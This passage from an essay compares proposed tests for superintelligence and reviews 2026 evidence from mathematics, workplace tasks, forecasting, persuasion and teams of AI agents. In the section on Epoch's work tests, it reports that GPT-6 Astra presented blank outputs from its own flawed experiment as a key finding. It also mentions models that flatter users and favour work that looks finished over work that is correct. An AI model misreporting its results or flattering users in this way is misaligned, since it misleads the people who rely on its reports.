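Long-range weather forecasting has a less definite limit. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. If they doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would add only about 20 days to a useful forecast, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. In the real atmosphere, errors in the smallest eddies grow much faster than that, so each further improvement in precision adds less time. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this could set an absolute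 limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, and the usual estimate has been about two weeks.

The true limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast may be higher. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used an AI weather model, GraphCast, to make forecasts that were still useful after more than 30 days. But they adjusted the starting conditions to fit the weather that followed, which a real forecaster can't do, and AI models may also understate how quickly tiny errors grow. Either way, nobody expects a forecast of the weather on a particular afternoon eight months from now.

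Most practical problems are only partly subject to such limits. A superintelligence could not predict whether it would rain on an outdoor wedding next summer, but it might design a much better tent for the event.

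## How can the boundary be tested?

A test for superintelligence has to make three parts of Bostrom's definition precise. "Practically every field" could mean 90% of fields or 99%. "Greatly exceeds" could mean slightly better results or results a thousand times better. The people in the comparison could be typical adults or the best team anyone could assemble. Researchers have proposed several tests, which differ mainly in how they specify these three parts. All of them measure only performance, so none checks Bostrom's other condition, that the candidate be an intellect.

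### Every task a computer could set

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general test in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Υ is the score of an agent *π*. The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze with a prize at the end or a game against a fixed opponent. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

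The factor 2^(−*K*) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program 1/1,048,576. There are infinitely many environments, so the total could be infinite if they all counted equally. The weights also reflect Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

Chess programs score very low on this measure, which is the right result. If the shortest program for simulating a game against a particular opponent were 2,000 bits long, winning that game would add at most 2^(−2000) to the score, which is a decimal point followed by about 600 zeros. Unfortunately, the measure also gives very little weight to surgery, diplomacy and most other things people care about, because no short program can simulate them. The difference between a hopeless surgeon and the best in the world would barely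 change the score. Genewein and colleagues, who use the formula as a theoretical guide, suggest that one could count only tasks of human interest, but strictly limiting the tasks in this way would lose many of the theory's mathematical guarantees.

Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can calculate *K*. If one could, someone could write a second program that goes through all strings of symbols in order until it finds one that takes more than a million bits to describe, and prints it. That second program might be only 10,000 bits long, but it would itself describe a string that was supposed to need more than a million. This contradiction means the first program can't exist. In practice, anyone who finds a short program for an environment can never be sure there isn't a shorter one.

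Legg and Joel Veness built an approximate version in 2011 by generating random programs in a very simple language and measuring how much reward various learning algorithms collected. The test ranked the algorithms in a sensible order, but its programs were very different from real tasks such as surgery.

*K* also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, describing the game would take very few bits, so chess would count heavily in the score. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can give a foolish agent a high score.

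The formula has a maximum score but no comparison group or pass mark. The maximum belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that also can't be computed. Genewein and colleagues point out that even AIXI might lose to a more specialized algorithm on a particular set of tasks. It is certain to win only when the set is broad enough. So it would be unreasonable to require a superintelligence to beat every specialized machine at its own task.

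### A separate column for narrow systems

Legg also worked on a much more practical scheme with Meredith Ringel Morris and other colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI* (2023) proposes a grid with five levels of performance and separate columns for narrow and general systems, with examples from that year.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | like an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
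| Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers | none |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none (artificial superintelligence) |

Narrow and general systems have separate columns, so a chess program like Stockfish can be at the highest level in the narrow column without counting as a superintelligence.

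The grid compares an AI only with adults who have the relevant skill. For an AI that writes English, the comparison group is people who are fluent in English. This is stricter than comparing it with everyone, because most people can't write English.

However, percentiles measure margin poorly. A tournament chess player at the 99th percentile would score only a few points in a hundred games against Magnus Carlsen, so the last percentile covers a very wide range of skill. Above that range, the grid makes no distinctions, so a program that barely beats Carlsen and one that never loses to him are both "superhuman". "Better than everyone" is also a fragile standard. Read literally, it would remove KataGo from the highest level because one player, Kellin Pelrine, learned how to capture its rings of stones.

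Morris and colleagues also leave breadth fairly open. A system reaches a level in the general column by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks, but they did not fix a list of tasks. They wanted a benchmark that could keep adding new ones, which is sensible, but it means a system could lose its level without getting any worse.

### Twice the gap between people

*AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, measures an AI's margin over the best person by how much people differ from one another. Roughly, it counts a system as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best person is at least twice that person's lead over the median professional. If *M* is the median professional's score and *B* is the best person's, the AI must score at least *B* + 2(*B* − *M*).

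Chess is one of the few fields where we can try this. If a typical professional is rated 2500, Carlsen's peak of 2882 is 382 points higher, so a program must exceed his peak by twice that, which requires a rating of 3646. Stockfish, at about 3650, just passes. If a typical professional is rated 2400, the program needs 3846, and Stockfish fails. The result therefore depends on which players can make a living from chess, and I don't think that should affect anyone's view of Stockfish.

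This method needs a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful. Suppose a typical translator produces 3,000 words a day and the best produces 6,000 of equal quality. If we measure the gap in words, it is 3,000, so an AI that must beat the best translator by twice the gap needs to produce 12,000. If we measure it in doublings, it is one, so the AI needs two more doublings, or 24,000. Both measures are reasonable. For novels or diplomacy, nobody has a scale at all.

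The rule can also set an impossible standard. If the median doctor diagnoses 90% of some set of cases correctly and the best doctor 98%, an AI would need to get 114% right. Yudkowsky's exception for tasks where nothing could do better solves this if someone can tell what the highest achievable accuracy is.

Still, unlike the grid, the rule defines how much better than the best person counts as "greatly". In most fields a lead of this size would be obvious, and the exact threshold would matter only for borderline cases.

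### Tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues propose the strictest test. They require an artificial superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, which excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold because they are too narrow. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably do better and finish at least ten times as fast.

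Limiting the experts to 2010 technology keeps the standard of comparison fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard would rise over time if the experts could use any tool. In the extreme case, they could spend their first few years building a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem, which nobody could have done with the technology of 2010.

The group can also organize itself however works best, including by leaving the whole task to its best member. Otherwise, a committee of ten thousand might write a worse novel than one of its members would alone, and so be easier to beat.

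Later in the same paper, Genewein and colleagues write that human intelligence "aggregates into superintelligent social and organizational entities". This doesn't fit their strict definition, because an organization of human experts can't outperform the best that a large group of human experts could do. They make the remark in passing, while discussing ways that many AGIs might combine into something greater, and probably mean only that an organization can do things its members can't. They also say that an AI at the level of human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. They therefore use the word in at least three ways, only one of which is their official definition.

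No one is going to hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years as a control group, but past research can serve as a rough substitute. Judges could list problems that whole research fields worked on from 2010 to 2020 without solving, and give an AI one year to solve each. They would have to choose the list in advance, because otherwise it would be easy to count only the problems the AI happened to solve.

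Genewein and colleagues mention another, much cheaper test. An AI might count as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to what it could do. One could compare how the AI performs alone and with experts helping. Stockfish already passes this test at chess. Genewein and colleagues prefer their other definition, partly because this one might be far harder to meet. If people can use an AI to extend their own abilities, they may do better with it than it does alone for a long time.

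### Being certain of a tiny lead

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a practical test based on ordinary statistics. The test divides tasks into families, such as software repairs or tax questions. An AI and a team of experts do the same tasks under the same conditions, and graders score each answer from 0 to 1.

For each task, the examiner subtracts the team's score from the AI's. If a family has *n* tasks, the average difference is *d* and the differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the AI's standardized margin is

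*m* = *d* / (*s*/√*n*)

The denominator is the standard error, which measures how far the average is likely to be off by chance. The AI wins a family if *m* is at least some threshold, for example 2. In a large family, an AI exactly as good as the experts would reach 2 by luck about 2% of the time.

The test then calculates coverage, the share of families that the AI wins. A superintelligence needs at least 95%, so if there are 20 families it can miss one. (A second part of the same rule requires it to win every family, which would make the 95% redundant. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the figure as a reminder.)

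This has two of the right features, since it counts fields and compares the AI with teams. But its margin is measured in standard errors, so it grows with the number of tasks even if the AI gets no better. Suppose an AI averages 0.82 and the experts 0.80, a difference of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.2/10 = 0.02, so *m* = 1 and the AI fails. On 10,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.2/100 = 0.002, so *m* = 10 and it passes. The extra tasks only make the examiner more certain that the AI is slightly better than the experts. Anyone whose AI is slightly better than the experts in every family could get it through this part of the test by making the families large enough, typically 400 tasks each.

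Conversely, an AI with a very large lead can fail if the family has few tasks, and Chojecki allows as few as five. On five tasks, an AI that beats the experts by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, gets an *m* of only about 1.7 and fails.

The examiner could fix this by subtracting two standard errors from the average lead and requiring the result to exceed some minimum, such as 0.2. The first AI would then fail even after 10,000 tasks, because 0.02 − 0.004 = 0.016. The second would pass after 100 tasks, because 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22. In families where experts score above 0.8, no AI could lead by 0.2, so those families would need harder tasks or an exception.

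Chojecki also requires that the AI deliver good work cheaply and keep improving itself without strongly diminishing returns. These properties may be useful to know about, but they have little to do with whether an AI is superintelligent. An AI that cured Alzheimer's disease at twice the price of a research institute would still be smarter than the institute.

The proposal also includes an overall index that detects lopsided abilities better than an ordinary average. It rates an AI from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, such as planning and memory, and combines the ratings using a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them rather than adding them. With equal weights, an AI that scores 1 on nine qualities and 0 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 0.9 but a geometric mean of 0. A savant therefore could not make up for a missing ability by excelling at another.

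Chojecki also proves that an AI at an earlier stage, "baby AGI", will become superintelligent in finite time. But the proof assumes that the AI's margin in every family keeps growing at some minimum rate until it passes the threshold, which is a large part of what the proof is supposed to show.

| Test | Breadth | Margin | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | every environment a computer can simulate | no pass mark | none |
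| *Levels of AGI*, top general level | most cognitive tasks | any lead | every skilled adult, one at a time |
| *AI 2027* | virtually all cognitive tasks | twice the best person's lead over the median professional | the best person |
| Genewein and colleagues | virtually all tasks | reliably better, and ten times as fast | tens of thousands of coordinated experts |
| Chojecki's coverage test | at least 95% of task families | two standard errors | teams of experts |

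All of these tests become harder to run as the AI gets better, because somebody has to set the tasks and mark the answers. This is easy when a chess game has a result, a forecast comes true or doesn't, or a computer can check a formal proof. But it is hard to see who could reliably grade a legal strategy better than any lawyer could think of, and graders might mark it down for being strange. According to Genewein and colleagues, measuring general intelligence beyond the human level with any finite set of tasks is an unsolved problem.

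### The official "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the United States government began using the term for AI in general. President Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first received 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). On 29 September he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other official documents.

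The law firm Wiley Rein says in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order leaves existing laws, regulations and contracts unchanged. The order also uses the existing legal definition of AI, so "Super Intelligence" means any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment.

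This definition doesn't specify how broad a system's abilities must be, whom it must outperform or by how much. Stockfish counts as a Super Intelligence because it decides what happens on a virtual chessboard. A spam filter also counts, even if it catches fewer unwanted messages than an office worker would. The definition excludes John von Neumann because it covers only machines.

The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to draft a proper definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. No draft seems to have become public by early December, although Kratsios may have submitted one privately. Wiley Rein warns that federal terminology could diverge from the language of state laws and international standards. A more basic risk is that a reader who sees that an agency has "adopted SI" may reasonably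 wonder whether to be alarmed.

Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions. One covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

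The first definition only requires a system to match people, and it doesn't specify which people. Researchers would usually call such a system AGI. The second definition is about power rather than intelligence. A system that was extraordinarily good at breaking into military computers might meet it even if it could do nothing else.

According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some of these abilities are much more ordinary than they sound; poker programs, for example, have successfully bluffed people for years.

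An earlier Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has a narrower definition. It covers AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. A system has to meet all three conditions, but here too it can meet the performance condition by only matching people.

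Lawmakers have a good reason to set the threshold this low. A ban that applied only to AI systems that already far surpassed every human expert might come too late to enforce. But a law against "superintelligence" with such a low threshold may cover many systems that are nothing like what Good or Bostrom had in mind.

Opponents of superintelligence outside government have used a definition much closer to Bostrom's. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it described as systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition includes breadth and a margin over humans, but "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,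 two of the founders of modern AI. A draft bill from the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centers, quotes the signatories' call for a prohibition.

### Applying the tests

These definitions were written for AI, but most also work for people and institutions if we drop the requirement that the candidate be a machine. The table below drops it from every test except the federal definition, which would have very little left without it.

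The scientific community is the hardest case. It is far ahead of any individual in much of science, so it would meet the *AI 2027* standard in many fields. It still fails the standard overall, because cognitive tasks also include telling jokes, negotiating a divorce and comforting a child, and no one has shown that the scientific community does these better than the best person. It does worse when compared with teams of experts, because the best teams in science are part of it.

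The definition in the bill by Sanders and Casar gives the strangest results, because it can be met by matching human performance across a broad range of tasks. A genius can do that, but so can most ordinary adults. A company can do it by giving each task to a suitable employee.

| Test | Chess program | Savant | Genius | Large company | World science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | very low score | human range | human range | unknown | unknown |
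| *Levels of AGI*, top general level | no: narrow | no: narrow | no: best in a few fields at most | no: too few fields | no: mainly science |
| *AI 2027* | no: one field | no: one or two fields | no: lead too small | no: too few fields | no: mainly science |
| Genewein and colleagues | no: one field | no: one or two fields | no: one person against thousands | no: can't beat the best possible group | no: can't beat the best possible group |
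| Chojecki's coverage test | no: wins one family | no: wins one or two at most | no: wins few, if any | no: wins some in its own business | no: roughly ties in science |
| US federal definition | **yes** | no: not a machine | no: not a machine | no: not a machine | no: not a machine |
| Sanders and Casar, first definition | no: one field | no: too uneven | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
| October 2025 statement | no: one field | no: one or two fields | no: lead too small | no: too few fields | no: mainly science |

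## Do today's AI models, alone or in teams, cross the boundary?

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude is harder to classify than a chess program or a savant. It can discuss almost any subject, so it isn't narrow. In 2026 such models solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, yet they still failed at work that a competent office employee does every week.

### Savant systems

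In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) calls language models savant systems because they far exceed people in some respects and fall well short in others. She counts them as general intelligences because they combine material from different subjects and respond flexibly to new situations, as dogs and octopuses do. A model can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but it may invent facts, agree too readily with the user, or repeat prejudices from its training data.

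Schneider thinks developers may never build a "strict AGI", her term for a system whose abilities match those of a normal human, although many writers expect AGI to come first and superintelligence soon afterward. By the time engineers have fixed a model's weaknesses, its speed and memory will be far beyond human level, and nobody would slow it down just to make it match a human. AI could therefore become superintelligent without ever having a humanlike mix of abilities, and people waiting for a humanlike machine might not notice.

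This depends on reading "human-level" as "no better than human". Many researchers use it to mean "at least as good as human", and by that standard every superintelligence is also an AGI. Schneider's practical point holds under both readings.

A savant system would still have to lose most of its weaknesses to become superintelligent. Schneider suggests that AI might remain deficient in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality. Bostrom's phrase "practically every field" leaves room for a minor weakness, such as setting crosswords, but probably not for this one, since judges, therapists and diplomats all rely on such reasoning.

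Kim Peek is the closest match among human savants. He had a vast memory for about fourteen subjects but struggled to explain a proverb. When Schneider finished her paper in January 2025, models were also much better at recalling knowledge than at using it to discover anything. That has since changed, most clearly in mathematics.

### Problems that had defeated everyone

Suppose someone places *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. The mathematician Paul Erdős found grids that do slightly better, and in 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* was large enough.

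In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved him wrong. For some exponent above 1, there are larger and larger arrangements that exceed his limit. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A quantity from calculus, the Jacobian determinant, shows whether such a formula squashes neighboring points together. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the formula never does. The conjecture was that such a formula also never sends two distant points to the same place, so another formula of the same kind can always undo it.

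A computer can check a counterexample by working out the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Speed alone helps little when there are many candidates and a near miss gives little guidance. Tao's comment is therefore some evidence that the search relied on good judgment about where to look. It doesn't show how good that judgment was, because failed searches are rarely reported.

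A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in November and was also found with AI. Genewein and colleagues also report that AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux.

Models have also become much better at unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% under the same standard conditions, and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A perfect score means playing about as efficiently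 as people do, so the test can show that a weakness has gone but not that a model is better than a person.

### Work that an employer would send back

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather background material and use tools, as an employee would. Graders applied the standards they use for colleagues, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over.

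In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center.

In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It reported these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful research assistant would have wondered whether the experiment was broken. In November, models still tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

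A model that scores 65% may have earned the easiest points, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to replacing an employee. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment. Mathematics is unusually well defined because a proof is right or wrong. A model can practice on millions of math problems with known answers, much as AlphaZero practiced chess, but nobody can supply millions of graded research plans.

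Epoch is one small employer with its own tastes, so the exact grades might differ elsewhere. But Epoch judges the work by the standard of a competent employee, which is far below the level of the best person in the world. A system that fails to meet Epoch's standard on ordinary research work can't greatly exceed the best human brains in practically every field.

### Are the gaps shrinking?

In February 2026, an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job with AI, and it failed every task. By October the leading models had reached 65%, and a month later Fable 5.2 had closed almost half of the remaining gap. The tests may understate progress, because removing tasks once models can do them makes every later round harder. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task, for example, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

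AI models improved even faster at mathematics. In June, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six of ten unpublished research problems, fewer than top mathematicians would have. By autumn, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, another set of research-level problems.

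*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 on a scale covering ten kinds of mental ability. GPT-5 was strong in reading, writing and general knowledge, but still did poorly at storing long-term memories. A reader of Hong and colleagues' article mentions a version of the score that penalizes uneven abilities, which lowers GPT-5's result to about 24%.

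A model's weaknesses can shrink while its abilities stay uneven, because its strengths keep growing too. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee combines many tests into an index. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The model came first on 206 professional tasks in 11 domains, including law, biology and chip design, but they describe it as bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz notes that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which is close to what Schneider meant by a savant system.

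### A prediction about forecasting

Some of AI's weaknesses might last because people already perform close to the best possible level. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that in many areas the remaining errors occur because the world is unpredictable, and that no amount of intelligence can remove them. They made the testable prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly if the humans work in teams, and especially if they have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

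The forecasting platform Metaculus has run the most direct test of the first half. Software developers enter AI bots, which estimate the probabilities of future events. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus treats the ten best bots as one team and the professionals as another, usually taking the median of each team's forecasts.

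For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the bots gave it 50% and the professionals 60%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
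| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals have won every time, but Wilson (2026) points out in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their latest lead is so small that chance could easily explain it. In the spring tournament, the margin of error with 99 questions was about 3.6 points either way. Detecting a one-point lead would take roughly 1,300 questions.

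Other comparisons look better for AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a separate, open contest, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken first and second place, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that AI probably now matches people with exceptional forecasting records on that benchmark. Good Judgment, which employs those forecasters, rejects that conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It describes a question about the US central bank on which an AI tied to market prices would have moved with the market, while the superforecasters barely changed their estimate and were right. Good Judgment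 also cites professional forecasters' large leads over AI on Metaculus, but those disappeared in 2026.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. That would take almost 16 doublings. Alexander believes him, but founders who boast at conferences are not a random sample. Such profits could also come from reacting to news before anyone else, which is useful but only one part of forecasting.

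The prediction about forecasting has held so far, because a tie is not a meaningful lead and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot last summer. But the test matches the prediction only loosely, since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about geopolitics, while the Metaculus questions also covered subjects such as sports and Tesla's car deliveries.

Their explanation is harder to judge. If people are near the ceiling, bots should catch up and then stop improving. The 2026 scores fit that, but they would look much the same if bots were about to pull ahead. The next few tournaments should show which is right, if they have enough questions.

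### Out-arguing the debate champions

The evidence on persuasion is very different. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters had three weeks' notice, paid research time and a choice of topics, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

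| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterward they made 54% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the estimate for AI.

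The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

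This looks much more like speed superintelligence than quality superintelligence. The AI gave people more arguments than any debater could type, but they were arguments a debater could have thought of. Its speed still counts as better performance, as it would for a typist.

None of these conversations asked anyone to act against their own interests, so they don't directly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The fourth experiment comes closer, because participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers who had worked for the charity's campaigns. But giving a few pence to a children's charity barely harms the donor. In a real test, AI would have to try to persuade people to do something that seriously harms them, such as giving their savings to a swindler, and no ethics committee would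 allow that.

The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the shift AI had produced in people's policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, there was no measurable difference in a new donation decision. AI has a clear lead in text conversations between strangers, a larger domain than chess but much smaller than persuasion as a whole. Experienced negotiators, or people's own friends, might do better.

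### What copying fixes

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web or running code. Agents can work in teams as people do, and a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. Copying removes several of the limits that keep human institutions from thinking better.

A company that has the chips can start a second copy of its best AI model in seconds, while a hospital may have to wait 15 years to train a second surgeon as good as its best one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years.

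Agents also exchange information much faster than people can talk. They mostly use ordinary text, which loses some of what a model has computed internally, but an agent can send another agent its full notes in a moment. It can also start a new copy of itself that has everything it has read so far.

Copies of an AI model have no careers to protect, so they have no reason to promote people out of favoritism or hide an awkward forecast from a rival department. But their shared goal may still be wrong. If a model favors work that looks finished over work that is correct, all its copies will too, and none of them will object.

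Two limits remain. First, some steps have to wait for others. A cancer drug trial with a two-year follow-up takes at least two years, however many agents are waiting for the results.

Shared errors are the other limit, and copying makes them worse. If the errors of several forecasters have a correlation of 0.8, averaging any number of them is no better than averaging 1.25 independent ones. The errors of copies of a single model may well be that correlated. Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that predicted the results of a football tournament agreed with one another far more often than they were right, so taking a majority vote did not improve their predictions.

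Having models review one another's work might not help much either. Epoch's models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a reviewer who shares the author's taste is likely to approve the author's mistakes.

### When teams of agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, is the most informative controlled comparison of single agents and teams. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same for both. Without an equal budget, a team might do better only because it usually does more computing.

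On a financial analysis task, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. One agent could examine a company's sales while another looked at its costs and a third at its competitors. But on a task that involved making objects in Minecraft, where every step uses up materials and changes what is possible next, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The agents spent much of their budget on messages, and none of them had the whole plan.

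Team design also affected how mistakes spread. When agents worked separately and combined their answers at the end, errors were about 17 times as common as with a single agent. A coordinator that checked the work reduced this to about four times. Teams helped less, or did harm, once a single agent could already do about 45% of a task. These experiments used models from 2025, so the 45% threshold has probably moved, but stronger models leave less for teammates to add.

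Anthropic reported a larger gain in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent that gave separate searches to several assistants did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own research test. Searching is ideal for a team because separate searches can run at the same time. The system also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic found that the amount of text alone explained most of the differences in performance on a similar test. A single agent allowed to use as much text might have achieved much of the same gain.

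Human groups sometimes outthink their best member, as they did with the letter codes. But in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Aneesh Pappu and colleagues found that teams of models consistently did worse than their most expert member, by as much as 38%, even when the researchers told the team who the expert was. The other agents looked for a compromise between the expert's view and their own, and larger teams compromised more.

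The Metaculus tournaments show a similar limit. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more bots lowered the score. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12, compared with −0.26 for the best ten, because the median forecast gave the weakest bots the same weight as the strongest.

Better organization could fix some of these failures. A team doesn't have to compromise with its expert or include its worst forecaster, and companies took centuries to learn how to manage people. But as with human groups, a team that gives each task to the member best at it only does as well as that member would alone.

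### A country of geniuses

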